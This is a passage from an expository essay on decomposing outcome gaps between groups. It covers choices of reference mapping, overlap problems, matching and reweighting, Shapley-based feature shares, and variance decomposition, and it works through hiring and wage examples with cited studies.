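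The left-hand side of this equation is the features part by definition: one mapping, averaged over two sets of people. On the right, we can replace G with e(X), because m(X) is the same for everyone with the same features and G averages e(X) among them. The last term of the covariance law is therefore p(1 − p) times the features part, which leaves

mapping part = E[e(X)(1 − e(X)) τ(X)] / (p(1 − p))

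In the running example, where e(x) is 0.6 or 0.4 and τ averages 0.15, this is 0.24 × 0.15 / 0.25, or 14.4 points again.

The factor e(x)(1 − e(x)) is largest where the groups are equally common and zero where only one is present. A large difference in outcomes therefore gets little weight where nearly everyone belongs to the same group.

### Group sizes and regression estimates

Many researchers don't calculate a split at all. They fit one regression to everybody, with the features and an indicator for group, and take the indicator's coefficient as the gap between comparable people. When every combination of features has its own indicator, that coefficient is

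E[e(X)(1 − e(X)) τ(X)] / E[e(X)(1 − e(X))]

The numerator is the same as in the pooled split. The denominator makes the result a weighted average of τ(x), with weights that depend on the groups' sizes. If nearly everyone is in A, e(x) is close to 1 almost everywhere, so e(x)(1 − e(x)) is close to B's share, 1 − e(x), and the result is close to an average over B's members. If nearly everyone is in B, the result is close to an average over A's members.

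Słoczyński expresses this as an approximation:

coefficient ≈ P(B) × (average of τ over A) + P(A) × (average of τ over B)

The regression coefficient weights each group's average τ by the other group's share of applicants. For the flat-rate employer, τ averages 24 points over A's applicants and 16 over B's. If 90% of applicants are from A, the coefficient is 16.8 points. If 10% are from A, it is 23.2 points, although the employer's hiring rates and each group's qualifications do not change. The average of τ over all applicants instead falls from 23.2 points to 16.8.

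Słoczyński recalculated several gaps between Black and white Americans to see how much this matters in practice. In a sample of children who entered kindergarten in 1998, about 14% of whom were Black, the regression estimate of the gap in mathematics was 0.068 standard deviations in the autumn. This was similar to the average over Black children, 0.051, but the average over all children was 0.113. The choice mattered much less for wages in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. For 2017, the regression estimate was 0.136 in log wages and the average over everyone was 0.131.

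The reverse case came from the National Supported Work programme, which gave work experience to very disadvantaged people in the 1970s. Of the 308 people in the sample, 79% were Black. With the fullest set of features, the regression estimate of the gap in log wages was 0.280, close to the average of 0.302 over white participants. The average over Black participants was 0.069, with a standard error of 0.169, which is too imprecise to establish its size. But the regression estimate is clearly closer to the average for the smaller group, as the formula implies.

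Słoczyński also found the reference that makes the mapping part equal to the average of τ over everyone. It weights each group's mapping by the other group's share of the population. A's mapping fills in what B's members would have got, so it should count in proportion to the number of people in B.

The table shows the mapping part of the flat-rate employer's 24-point gap under each reference.

| Reference | Weight on A's mapping | Equal groups | A is 90% | A is 10% |
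|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's mapping | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| B's mapping | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Equal weights (Reimers) | ½ | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A's share (Cotton) | p | 20 | 16.8 | 23.2 |
| B's share (Słoczyński) | 1 − p | 20 | 23.2 | 16.8 |
| Pooled (Neumark) | e(x) | 19.2 | 16.6 | 22.9 |

### When comparable people are missing

In all these examples, both groups had members at both qualification levels. Suppose instead that every applicant from A is highly qualified. Then A has no hiring rate for less qualified applicants, so we can't apply A's mapping to B's less qualified applicants. We can still use B's mapping as the reference, since B has applicants at every level where A does.

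Full overlap means that e(x) is strictly between 0 and 1 for all features that occur. A split that uses one group's mapping requires only that this group have members wherever the other group does. In *Gender gap in the desired wages* (2025), some subgroups of job applicants contain no women. Older women, for instance, are virtually absent from certain occupations. The study therefore adjusts the men's features to match the women's, which requires only that the women have comparable men. The lack of overlap determines the choice of reference here, even if the analyst's theory of discrimination favors a different one.

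More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because analysts often use it to describe people in more detail. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, studied 1.7 million employees in Switzerland. According to Flachaire and Picard, 55% of the women in the private sector had no comparable men, even when the comparison used only the ten features that best explained men's wages.

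Analysts traditionally fill in the missing averages by extrapolation. In the earlier wage example, B's members earn $9 plus $0.80 per year of experience. If nobody in B has more than 20 years of experience, the equation still predicts $37 for someone with 35 years, but the data contain no wages to check that prediction against. Flachaire and Picard think the problem went largely unnoticed for so long because a straight line always produces a prediction.

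Another option is trimming, which removes people who have too few counterparts in the other group. Analysts often remove people when the chance that someone with their features is in the reference group is below 1% or 5%, but there is no agreed threshold. The result also depends on whether the removed people still count in the average. Suppose B's mapping is the reference, 100 of A's 500 members have no counterparts, and the average difference for the other 400 is 15 points. If we keep all 500 in the calculation and assume no difference for the 100, the mapping part is 12 points. If we drop the 100, it is 15 points but describes only 400 people.

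Matching pairs people who have the same features and compares their outcomes, without assuming any equation. Hugo Ñopo's 2008 version for wage gaps treats the contributions of unmatched people as separate components of the gap, so nobody has to guess what a woman would earn with features that no woman has. Suppose that 80% of men have female counterparts and earn $20 an hour on average, while the other 20% earn $30. The average for all men is $22. If every woman has a male counterpart and women earn $17 on average, the gap is $5. Of this, $2 comes from the unmatched men, since removing them would lower the men's average from $22 to $20. The remaining $3 is the gap between the matched men and the women, which we can split into a features part and a mapping part as usual.

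Reweighting changes how much each person counts until one group's features match the other's. To find what B would get under A's mapping, count each member of A

p_B(x) / p_A(x) = [(1 − e(x)) / e(x)] × [p / (1 − p)]

times. In the running example, each highly qualified applicant from A counts as 0.4/0.6, or two thirds of a person, and each of the others counts as 0.6/0.4, or one and a half. The reweighted hiring rate is (210 × ⅔ + 60 × 1.5) / 500 = 46%, the same counterfactual average as before. But where A's share is only 1% and the groups are equally large overall, each member of A counts as 99 people, and the result may depend on a handful of individuals.

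Double machine learning combines prediction with reweighting. Flexible algorithms such as random forests or neural networks estimate both the outcome mapping and e(x). If A's mapping is the reference, the analyst subtracts each B member's actual outcome from the outcome predicted under A's mapping, then adds a correction based on the prediction errors for A's members, reweighted to match B's features. If the predictions are too low for people like those in B, the correction offsets the error. The analyst fits the algorithms on one part of the data and calculates the averages on another, so that no one's own outcome affects the prediction for them. Small errors in the two sets of predictions then have little effect on the result, and ordinary confidence intervals are valid.

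Flachaire and Picard extended this method to mixed references. For the pooled one, their estimator is the average of

(Y − m(X)) · (G − e(X)) / (p(1 − p))

over everyone in the data. The product of the two differences measures how far outcome and group vary together among people with the same features, so this is the first term of the covariance law again, divided by p(1 − p). Unlike reweighting, it never divides by e(x) or 1 − e(x), so a rare kind of person can't dominate the result. They also proved that the estimator must suit the reference. An estimator built on separate mappings for A and B is reliable when the weight w is a fixed number, and one built on the pooled mapping is reliable when w is e(x), but swapping them removes the protection against small prediction errors. In 200 simulations, the mismatched estimates did approach the true value as the sample grew. Their confidence intervals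 shrank faster than their errors, however, and so missed the true value more and more often.

The choice of method can change the split considerably. Strittmatter and Wunsch found that the unexplained part of the Swiss pay gap fell by up to 39% when they kept the linear decomposition but restricted it to comparable men and women and used a more flexible wage equation. Matching gave estimates up to 50% smaller than the linear ones. Some of this reduction may come from removing extrapolation errors, and some from a change in whom the estimate describes, because it excludes women without comparable men, whose pay gap could differ from other women's.

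### Features that reveal the group

The pooled reference avoids both extrapolation and extreme weights because it gives little weight to feature values where one group is rare. But with this reference, adding features can shrink the mapping part even if those features are unrelated to the outcome.

The law of total variance, applied to group membership itself, shows by how much. It says that

p(1 − p) = E[e(X)(1 − e(X))] + Var(e(X))

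Let R² be Var(e(X)) / (p(1 − p)), the fraction of the variance in group membership that the features account for. Dividing by p(1 − p) shows that E[e(X)(1 − e(X))] / (p(1 − p)) equals 1 − R², so the pooled mapping part is

(1 − R²) × E[e(X)(1 − e(X)) τ(X)] / E[e(X)(1 − e(X))]

The second factor is the weighted average that a regression with a group indicator estimates. In the running example, R² is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 and the weighted average is 15 points, so the product is (1 − 0.04) × 15 = 14.4 points.

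Flachaire and Picard illustrate the danger with hair length, which predicts sex well and should not affect pay. Suppose our employer's file also records whether applicants have short hair, which makes no difference to anyone's chance of a job. At both qualification levels, 90% of A and 10% of B have short hair. The mapping part stays at 16 points with A's mapping as the reference and at 14 with B's. With the pooled mapping, it falls from 14.4 points to 5.3, and the features part rises from 9.6 to 18.7.

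If all of A and none of B had short hair, e(x) would be 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B, so e(x)(1 − e(x)) would always be zero. The pooled mapping would reproduce A's actual hiring rate for short hair and B's for long hair. The pooled split would therefore assign all 24 points to the features, even though the employer's decisions were the same as before. Splits based on one group's mapping would fail more visibly, because neither group would have comparable people in the other.

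Critics of Neumark's reference object mainly to this shrinkage. Fortin (2008) and Elder and colleagues (2010) argued that a regression without a group indicator gives biased coefficients, because the coefficients on features that are more common in A include part of A's advantage. Fortin's remedy was to include the indicator and use its coefficient as the mapping part, which removes the factor 1 − R². Flachaire and Picard reply that the bias is irrelevant if the aim is to estimate the pooled mapping, which is by definition an average over both groups. They are right that the regression can estimate this average correctly, but that doesn't make it a good reference. In the hair example, the estimate of 5.3 points is accurate but poorly describes how the employer treats equally qualified applicants.

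Shrinkage also doesn't always make the pooled mapping part the smallest. In one of Flachaire and Picard's counterexamples, A's members do worse than B's in two categories and better in a third. The mapping part is 0.2 with either group's mapping but 0.344 with the pooled one. The first two categories are split 80 to 20 between the groups and the third is split evenly, so the pooled reference gives relatively more weight to the category where A does better.

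They advise excluding features that predict the group but are irrelevant to the outcome, and publishing R² whenever the reference is pooled. Adding hair length to the employer's file would raise R² from 0.04 to about 0.65.

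## Can the gap be assigned to individual features?

The splits so far treat the features as a single block. Readers of a pay study usually want to know how much of the gap is associated with schooling and how much with experience. A detailed decomposition assigns each feature a share of the features part and, in many studies, of the mapping part.

In a linear model, the features part is a sum with one term per feature. Each term is the difference between the groups' averages for that feature times its reference coefficient. In Oaxaca's example of university professors, the features part of the gap in log salaries is 0.176. Experience contributes 0.074 of this, publications 0.049, highest degree 0.042, teaching field 0.010 and seniority 0.007, while contract length and race together subtract 0.006. Each coefficient holds the other features fixed, so experience's share excludes any effect it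 has through publications. The analyst's choice of features and reference fully determines these shares.

### Moving the zero point of a scale

In a linear model, the mapping part is the sum of the difference in constants and one term for each feature, which is the difference in the feature's coefficients times its average in B. In the earlier wage example, the hourly wage is $10 plus $1 per year of experience in A, and $9 plus $0.80 per year in B, whose members average 10 years. The constants contribute $1 of the $3 mapping part, and experience contributes 10 × $0.20 = $2. A feature's term doesn't necessarily measure how much unequal rewards for that feature add to the gap.

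If we instead measure experience as years above or below 20, the same wages are $30 plus $1 per year in A and $25 plus $0.80 per year in B. B's average is now −10, so experience contributes −$2 and the constants contribute $5, which still total $3. If we put the zero at c years, experience contributes (10 − c) × $0.20, which can be any amount depending on c. The features part stays at $2 because subtracting c from both groups' averages doesn't change the difference between them.

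Zero years of experience is at least a meaningful starting point. Measured from there, $1 is the predicted gap between new workers, and $2 is how much the gap grows over ten years. A test score or a year of birth has no natural zero.

### The omitted category

Categorical features have the same problem. A regression with a constant can't also include an indicator for every category, because the indicators always add up to 1 and so duplicate the constant. The analyst therefore omits one category. Its average outcome becomes the constant, and the other coefficients measure differences from that average.

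In the hiring example, the mapping part is 16 points with A's mapping as the reference. If we omit the lower level, the constants are the hiring rates at that level, 30% in A and 10% in B, so they contribute 20 points. The coefficient for high qualification is 70 − 30 = 40 points in A and 60 − 10 = 50 points in B, and 40% of B's applicants are highly qualified, so qualification contributes 0.4 × (40 − 50) = −4 points. If we omit the higher level instead, the constants contribute 70 − 60 = 10 points and qualification contributes 0.6 × (−40 + 50) = 6 points. Two analysts using the same data could therefore disagree about whether qualification narrows or widens the unexplained gap.

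The choice of omitted category also matters in real data. The type of degree contributed −0.193 to a mapping part of 0.090 when Oaxaca used professors without an advanced degree as the omitted category, but −0.011 when he used those with a PhD. The contribution of the constants changed by an offsetting amount, and no other figure changed.

F. L. Jones pointed out the problem in 1983, in a critique of Blinder's method, and called the resulting values "inherently arbitrary". Oaxaca and Ransom (1999), in *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, showed that the problem affects the contribution of any set of indicators to the unexplained part, but not to the explained part. In the hiring example, qualification accounts for all 8 points of the features part whichever level we omit. With three or more categories, this holds only for the set as a whole. The contribution of a single category,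 such as a master's degree, depends on the omitted category even in the features part.

### Repairs and their cost

*A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Yun, 2003) proposes omitting each category in turn and averaging the results. This takes only one regression, because averaging is equivalent to making each group's category coefficients add up to zero. In the hiring example, qualification then contributes 1 point, the average of −4 and 6.

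A formula shows what this repair does. Suppose we measure qualification from a baseline that gives weight w to the higher level and 1 − w to the lower one. The constants are then 30 + 40w in A and 10 + 50w in B, so

constants' contribution = 20 − 10w
qualification's contribution = 10w − 4

Omitting the lower level sets w to 0, omitting the higher level sets it to 1, and Yun's average sets it to ½. The average gives every category the same weight regardless of its size, so the result depends on how many categories each level is split into. Suppose the employer splits the lower level by whether applicants have a diploma, and within each group those with and without one are hired at the same rate. With three categories, w falls to ⅓ and qualification's contribution changes from 1 point to −0.7, although the employer treats everyone as before.

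Weighting the categories by their size would avoid this, but Yun rejects it for another reason. If the weights are each group's own shares, the constants become the group averages, 54 and 30, and their difference is the entire 24-point gap. Qualification then gets −8 points in the mapping part, which cancels its 8 points in the features part. This cancellation happens with any data, because each group's coefficients average zero over its own members.

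| Baseline for qualification | Constants | Qualification | Mapping part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level omitted | 20 | −4 | 16 |
| Higher level omitted | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Simple average of two levels | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Simple average, lower level divided in two | 16.7 | −0.7 | 16 |
| Each group's own average | 24 | −8 | 16 |

Yun offers no repair for continuous features, which have infinitely many possible zero points, and recommends following the custom of the field.

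We can divide the mapping part among people instead of features without choosing a baseline. In the hiring example, B's highly qualified applicants account for 4 of the 16 points and its other applicants for 12. These figures show where unequal outcomes are concentrated, but not which feature is responsible.

Some researchers have stopped dividing the mapping part by feature. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), for example, gives detailed contributions only for the explained part, and only for blocks of features.

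### When features interact

The features part is harder to divide when one feature's effect on the outcome depends on another feature. Suppose an employer pays a $10 bonus only to workers who have both a degree and experience. In A, 60% have a degree and 50% have experience. In B, the figures are 40% and 20%. If the two features are independent in each group, 30% of A and 8% of B get the bonus, so the average bonuses are $3.00 and $0.80. The employer applies the same rule to both groups, so the whole $2.20 gap belongs to the features part.

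To find each feature's share, we can change B's features to A's one at a time. If we start with degrees, 60% × 20% = 12% of B would get the bonus. That raises the average by $0.40, and changing experience adds the other $1.80. If we start with experience, 40% × 50% = 20% would get the bonus. That raises the average by $1.20, and changing degrees adds the other $1.00. Degrees add more in the second case because more people already have the experience that the bonus also requires.

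The usual remedy comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the proceeds of a joint effort by averaging what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are features. Let v(H) be the average outcome under the reference mapping when the features in the set H come from A and the others from B. With K features, the share of feature k is

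Σ_H [ |H|! (K − |H| − 1)! / K! ] · [ v(H ∪ {k}) − v(H) ]

where the sum runs over all sets H that leave out k, and |H| is the number of features in H. In the example, degrees get ($0.40 + $1.00)/2 = $0.70 and experience gets $1.50. The shares always add up to the features part. Features that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares, and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. Shapley's rule is the only one that has these properties and also gives shares that add up when two games are combined.

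But the rule doesn't determine v, which requires an average outcome for people with A's degrees and B's experience. We assumed that the two features are independent in this mixed population, but the population is hypothetical, so we can't check this. If 60% have a degree and 20% have experience, anywhere from 0% to 20% could have both. Changing degrees first could therefore lower the average bonus by $0.80 or raise it by as much as $1.20.

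Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, addresses this by pairing members of A with members of B who are as similar as possible. Each mixed person combines some features of one partner with the remaining features of the other. If the groups have identical features, everyone gets an exact match, and exchanging features within a pair changes nothing. Random pairing lacks this property. The property is a sensible requirement, but Koh acknowledges that such requirements may leave more than one way of pairing. The pairing matters only if features interact. In a linear model, each feature's share of the gap is the difference between its group averages times the average of the two groups' coefficients.

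Koh also keeps the mapping separate from the features. Koh first splits the gap into a mapping part and a features part, which gives Kitagawa's 15 and 9 points in the hiring example, and then divides only the features part among the individual features. If the mapping and the individual features were all players in one game, the mapping would change in some orders after only some of the features had changed, and this could alter the split between the mapping and the features.

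### Shapley values and unfair predictions

Research on algorithmic decisions uses Shapley values to explain why a model favors one group. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) presents an early method that splits the demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' average decisions, into a share for each feature. This method leaves out a feature by averaging over its values in the model's input, whereas Koh's method keeps B's values for that feature. The shares therefore measure different things, even though both methods use Shapley's formula. Neither method accounts for how one feature may cause another, a limitation of such shares that *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out.

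*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) shows how much a feature's share of the gap can depend on the rule used to divide it. Its model, trained on US census data, predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year from age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. Among people who earned that much, the share it correctly identified was about 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. Shapley's rule assigns 21.5 points of this gap to age, 14.1 to hours, 3.4 to education and −14.8 to marital status. The equal surplus rule, which assigns each feature the gap it produces alone and divides the remainder equally, gives 40.9 points to age, nearly double Shapley's figure, and −7.6 to education. Neither figure for education differs significantly from zero.

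They apply five rules and consider a feature a source of unfairness if the difference between men and women is significant under at least three of them. Age, hours and marital status pass this test. The vote is weaker evidence than one among five independent rules would be, because one of the rules is the average of Shapley's and the equal surplus rule. The −14.8 for marital status averages the effects of adding it to every combination of the other features, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing marital status from the finished model, which is only one of those cases.

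Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also note that a model can have no overall gap even when individual features make large contributions in opposite directions. Large feature contributions are therefore not evidence of a large disparity.

### Blaming the mapping when both groups have the same one

A nonlinear model has no coefficients to compare, so dividing its mapping part among features would need a more general method. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) studied methods that write a mapping as a constant plus a component for each feature and each combination of features. A feature's share of the mapping part is A's component minus B's component, averaged over B's members. If both groups have the same mapping, every share should be zero, but two popular methods can give nonzero shares.

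The first is functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). When features are independent, its constant is the group's average outcome. A feature's component is the average outcome among people with a given value of that feature, minus the constant. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ in both groups. The first feature averages μ in A and zero in B, and the second averages zero in both. The gap is μ, and all of it comes from the difference in the first feature's distribution.

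| Component | Calculated in A | Calculated in B | Share of the mapping part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | μ | 0 | μ |
| First feature | x₁ − μ | x₁ | −μ |
| Second feature | x₂ | x₂ | 0 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The groups have identical mappings, and the shares correctly add up to a total mapping part of zero. But the individual shares make it look as if A gets less for the first feature and more for reasons unrelated to either feature. This happens because each group's own average serves as the baseline, which also caused the −8 points in the hiring example. Averaging over different orders would not help here, because the two components differ by μ for every person.

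The second method, accumulated local effects, starts at a feature's lowest value and adds up the average slope of the mapping as the feature rises. It then shifts the result to average zero in the group. Suppose the outcome is x₁x₂ in both groups, with independent features. The averages of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 in B, and 0 and μ in A. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 0 in B and μ in A. The first feature's component is therefore zero in B and μx₁ in A. Since x₁ averages 1 in B, the feature's share of the mapping part is μ, even though the mapping is the same in both groups. The gap is also zero, since the average outcome is zero in both groups. The component for the two features together gets −μ, which cancels the error in the total.

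Quintero and colleagues proved that such errors are hard to avoid with functional ANOVA. If the mapping is a sum of separate terms for independent features, every share is zero only when each term has the same average in both groups, so no feature contributes to the gap. The method avoids errors for every possible mapping only if the groups have identical feature distributions.

Their general condition is that a method must give the same components whatever the distribution of the features. Any method that meets this condition is always safe. They also proved the converse for discrete features, under some smoothness assumptions: any method that is always safe meets the condition. They conjectured that the converse also holds for continuous features.

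A short argument for the converse also appears to cover continuous features. Suppose a method is always safe and B is fixed. Whatever A's distribution is, A's component must then have the same average over B's members as B's own component. Any two versions of A therefore yield components with equal averages over B. Since this holds for every possible B, the two components must be the same function, except perhaps at values that almost nobody has.

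One way to meet the condition is to calculate the components from a uniform distribution, in which all combinations of feature values are equally common. An older version of functional ANOVA does this. But many of those combinations may not occur in the data, and a flexible model's predictions for them can be meaningless. Quintero and colleagues do not resolve this conflict.

Using one realistic distribution for both groups would also prevent the error, because identical mappings would then have identical components. But choosing that distribution is the same as choosing w in the hiring example. If we use the distribution of qualifications among A's applicants, w is 0.6 and qualification gets 2 of the 16 points in the mapping part, but if we use the distribution among B's applicants, w is 0.4 and qualification gets none.

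## What does splitting the variance add to splitting the average?

The gap compares two averages, so it leaves out how much outcomes vary within each group. Two groups can have the same average wage even though wages are much harder to predict in one of them. The law of total variance accounts for this variation, and we can apply it first to the groups themselves.

Let D be the gap and p be A's share of the population. A's average is then (1 − p)D above the overall average, and B's is pD below it. The variance of these two averages, weighted by group size, is

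p · (1 − p)²D² + (1 − p) · p²D² = p(1 − p)D²

This is the between-group variance, which in the running example is 0.25 × 0.24² = 0.0144. The average variance within the groups is half of A's 0.2484 plus half of B's 0.21, or 0.2292. Adding the between-group variance gives the total of 0.2436, so the difference between the groups makes up about 6% of the variance in hiring.

### Why 6% can be a large gap

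A's applicants are 24 points more likely to get a job than B's, or 1.8 times as likely, yet group accounts for only 6% of the variance in outcomes. The share is small because outcomes differ so much within each group, with 46% of A's applicants turned away and 30% of B's getting jobs. Knowing an applicant's group therefore reduces the squared error of our predictions by only 6%. The 6% measures how well group predicts individual results, so its small size doesn't mean that group hardly matters for getting a job.

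The share also depends on the sizes of the groups, so it can fall without B's applicants being any better off. If B supplied only 5% of the applicants and all the hiring rates stayed the same, p(1 − p) would fall from 0.25 to 0.0475, and the share would fall to about 1%.

The share also doesn't show which group has the higher average, because the formula squares the gap. Exchanging the two groups' hiring rates would leave the between-group variance at 0.0144. Similarly, if sex accounts for 6% of the variance in pay, we can't tell from that figure which sex earns more.

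We can apply the law again inside each group, splitting by qualification. In A, 60% of applicants are highly qualified and the hiring rates for the two qualification levels differ by 0.40, so the features contribute 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.40² = 0.0384 to the group's variance. The remaining 0.21 is residual variance, the variance among people in the same group with the same features. In B, the features contribute 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.50² = 0.06 and the residual variance is 0.15.

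| Source of variance | A | B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups | | | 0.0144 |
| Features, within groups | 0.0384 | 0.06 | 0.0492 |
| Residual | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| **Total** | **0.2484** | **0.21** | **0.2436** |

The order matters here too. If we sort by qualification first, it accounts for 0.0576 of the total variance, and adding group accounts for another 0.006, so group's share is 2.5% instead of 6%. Group and qualification together account for 0.0636 in either order.

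### Explaining variance and explaining a gap

Qualification explains 15% of the variance within A and 29% of the variance within B. With A's mapping as the reference, it accounts for a third of the gap between the groups' averages. We can't work out the share of the gap from the shares of the variance, or the other way around.

Suppose half the members of each group have a degree. In A, everyone with a degree earns $30 an hour and everyone else earns $20. In B, the wages are $25 and $15. Degrees explain all of the variance within each group, because members with the same education earn the same wage. But they explain none of the $5 gap in average wages, because degrees are equally common in both groups.

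A factor can also explain all of the gap but little of the variance within each group. Suppose that a degree adds $5 to the average wage in both groups, that 60% of A and 40% of B have one, and that the residual variance in each group is 144. Degrees then contribute 0.24 × 5² = 6 to the variance within each group, which is 4% of the total of 150. The gap in average wages is 0.2 × $5 = $1, and degrees explain all of it.

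The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point in 1970 with an example about seeds. One handful from a bag of genetically varied maize seed is planted in a uniform medium with every nutrient the plants need. A second handful from the same bag is planted in a medium that is equally uniform but short of some nutrients. Within each plot, all the variation in height is genetic, because the plants share the same conditions. The difference in average height between the plots is entirely due to the nutrients. Genes are the features here, with nearly the same distribution in both handfuls, and the nutrients change the outcome mapping.

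Lewontin was answering the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had argued that genes probably contributed to the difference in average IQ between Black and white Americans. Jensen based part of his case on the high heritability of IQ, meaning that genetic differences cause a large fraction of its variance within a population. According to the *Lewontin vs. Jensen debate*, a summary of the exchange, Jensen called Lewontin's argument a straw man.

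Block (1995), in *How heritability misleads about race*, argues that high heritability within a group doesn't even make a genetic difference between groups likely. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because wearers and non-wearers differed in their chromosomes, though no gene made anyone wear earrings. Block accepts for the sake of argument that IQ is 60% heritable among white Americans and that the gap is 15 points. Even then, there may be no genetic difference between the groups, or one that favours either group, since their environments might differ by enough to produce a gap of more than 15 points. Average IQ in the Netherlands rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, far too quickly for genetic change to be a plausible cause. So differences in environment can be large enough, although this doesn't show what caused the gap between the American groups.

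Kitagawa's warning about regression rests on the same distinction. Oaxaca and Sierminska quote her as saying that a gap in rates is "not the equivalent of a concept like total variance". Contributions to a gap can be positive or negative, so they can cancel, whereas a variance is an average of squares and can't be negative.

Variance shares can also mislead about what would happen if a cause disappeared. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, points out that removing a source of variance can increase the total. This happens in the running example if the employer applies A's hiring rates to everyone. The gap falls from 24 points to 8, and the between-group variance falls from 0.0144 to 0.0016. But the overall hiring rate rises from 42% to 50%, which raises the total variance from 0.2436 to 0.25. Lewontin explains that each share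 depends on the mix of conditions in the population at the time. When causes interact, the shares don't measure separate contributions, just as the volumes of brick and mortar in a wall don't measure how much work was done by the man who laid the bricks and the man who mixed the mortar for him.

### Splitting a difference in variance

A's variance exceeds B's by 0.0384. (By coincidence, this is also the features' contribution within A.) We can split this difference the same way we split the gap in averages, by giving one group the other's features.

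With A's mapping and B's features, the hiring rate is 46%, so the variance is 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.2484. This equals A's actual variance, at a hiring rate of 54%, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is greatest at 50% and falls equally on either side. Features therefore account for none of the difference in variance and the mapping accounts for all 0.0384, although features account for a third of the gap in hiring rates.

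If we use B's mapping instead, A's features give a hiring rate of 40% and a variance of 0.24. The features part is then 0.24 − 0.21 = 0.03, or 78% of the difference, and the mapping part is 0.0084. We have to choose a reference, as we did when splitting the gap.

For hiring, the rate determines the variance, so this exercise adds no new information about the groups. Wages are different, because two groups with the same average can have any amount of spread. Western and Bloome (2009), in *Variance Function Regressions for Studying Inequality*, use a split with three parts. Write r_g(x) for the difference between the average outcome of people in group g with features x and the average of the whole group, and s²_g(x) for the residual variance among those people. Then the difference in variance is

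Σₓ [p_A(x) − p_B(x)] · [r_A(x)² + s²_A(x)]
+ Σₓ p_B(x) · [r_A(x)² − r_B(x)²]
+ Σₓ p_B(x) · [s²_A(x) − s²_B(x)]

The top line measures composition, the middle line measures differences between the averages at each level of the features, and the bottom line measures residual variance. In the hiring example they are −0.0064, −0.0152 and 0.06, for a total of 0.0384. The composition part was zero above but isn't here, because r_A measures distances from A's actual hiring rate of 54%. Exchanging the features would change the rate to 46%, and the square of this 8-point shift is 0.0064.

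Western and Bloome applied the split to changes over time, with 1970 as group B and 2005 as group A. Among American men aged 25 to 55 who worked full-time all year, the variance of log earnings rose by 0.179. They sorted the men by race, experience and education. If the residual variances had stayed at their 1970 levels, the rise would have been 0.069, so growing differences among men with the same recorded features account for about 61% of it. With education levels held at those of 1970, the rise would have been slightly larger. But Western and Bloome note that an earlier study by Lemieux, which used hourly wages from different survey files, found large effects of composition, so the result depends on the data.

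### Residual variance as an outcome

Analysts usually treat residual variance as noise. It may instead measure something that matters to the people concerned, such as how insecure their income is. Variance function regression estimates one equation for the average outcome and another for the residual variance:

average = β₀ + β₁x₁ + …
log(residual variance) = λ₀ + λ₁x₁ + …

The logarithm ensures that the predicted variance is positive. An analyst can fit the first equation by ordinary regression, square its prediction errors and use these squares as the outcome in the second equation. The analyst then refits the first equation, giving less weight to people with higher estimated variances. Repeating these steps until the estimates settle gives the maximum likelihood solution.

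Western and Bloome used this method to study 517 men who had been interviewed in prison between 1983 and 2000 for a long-running American survey. They compared each man's earnings before and after prison, adjusting for age, schooling, work experience, drug use and other characteristics. Average earnings were about 28% lower after release, and the residual variance of log earnings was about 59% higher. An ordinary regression would have estimated the fall in average earnings but not the rise in uncertainty.

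Comparing each man with himself removes stable differences between men, but other things may have changed around the time of imprisonment. Also, if the equation for the average omits something important, its residuals will be wrong, and so will the variance equation, which uses their squares. A higher residual variance can reflect unrecorded factors or errors in reported earnings as well as insecurity.

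### Gaps at different points of the distribution

The average and the variance together can still miss differences at the extremes. One group could be as likely as another to earn a mid-level wage but much less likely to reach the top tenth. Quantiles, such as the median or the wage that 90% of workers don't exceed, directly describe specific points in the wage distribution. But the law of total expectation doesn't apply to quantiles. A group's median, for example, is generally not the average of its subgroups' medians.

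*Explaining Disparities at Quantiles* (Baum and Zhou, 2023) avoids this problem by turning each quantile into a yes-or-no outcome. It uses a quantile of the overall distribution as a cutoff and compares the share of each group above it. Being above the cutoff is an outcome like getting a job, so the split from the hiring example applies without change. A worker's rank in the distribution is the share of all cutoffs that the worker exceeds. Averaging the gaps over all cutoffs therefore gives the gap in average rank, and averaging their two parts gives the two parts of that gap.

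One study compared the wages of American men in unions with those of men outside them. At the low end of the wage distribution, union members' greater experience explained much of their advantage. In the middle, differences in workers' features explained little of the gap, partly because union members had more experience but less education. At the top, union members earned less than non-members, whose higher education outweighed the union wage premium. Splitting only the average gap would have combined these three patterns into one result.

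### Between-group variance and equal opportunity

Some economists measure unequal opportunity by the between-group share of variance. They sort people into "types" by circumstances people don't choose, such as sex or parents' education. On this view, differences between the types' average incomes are unfair, while differences within a type reflect effort and other things people are responsible for.

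*Inequality of Opportunity and Variance Decomposition* (Bonacini, Costa and Pignataro, 2026) applies this measure to household incomes in 16 European countries. The circumstances that define its types are sex, migrant background, and parents' education and occupation. The between-type share for all the countries together was 8% in 2005, 5% in 2011 and about 5.5% in 2019. The paper's figures for separate countries imply shares from 8% in Greece to 23% in Poland. The combined share is probably lower because differences in income between countries add to the variation within types.

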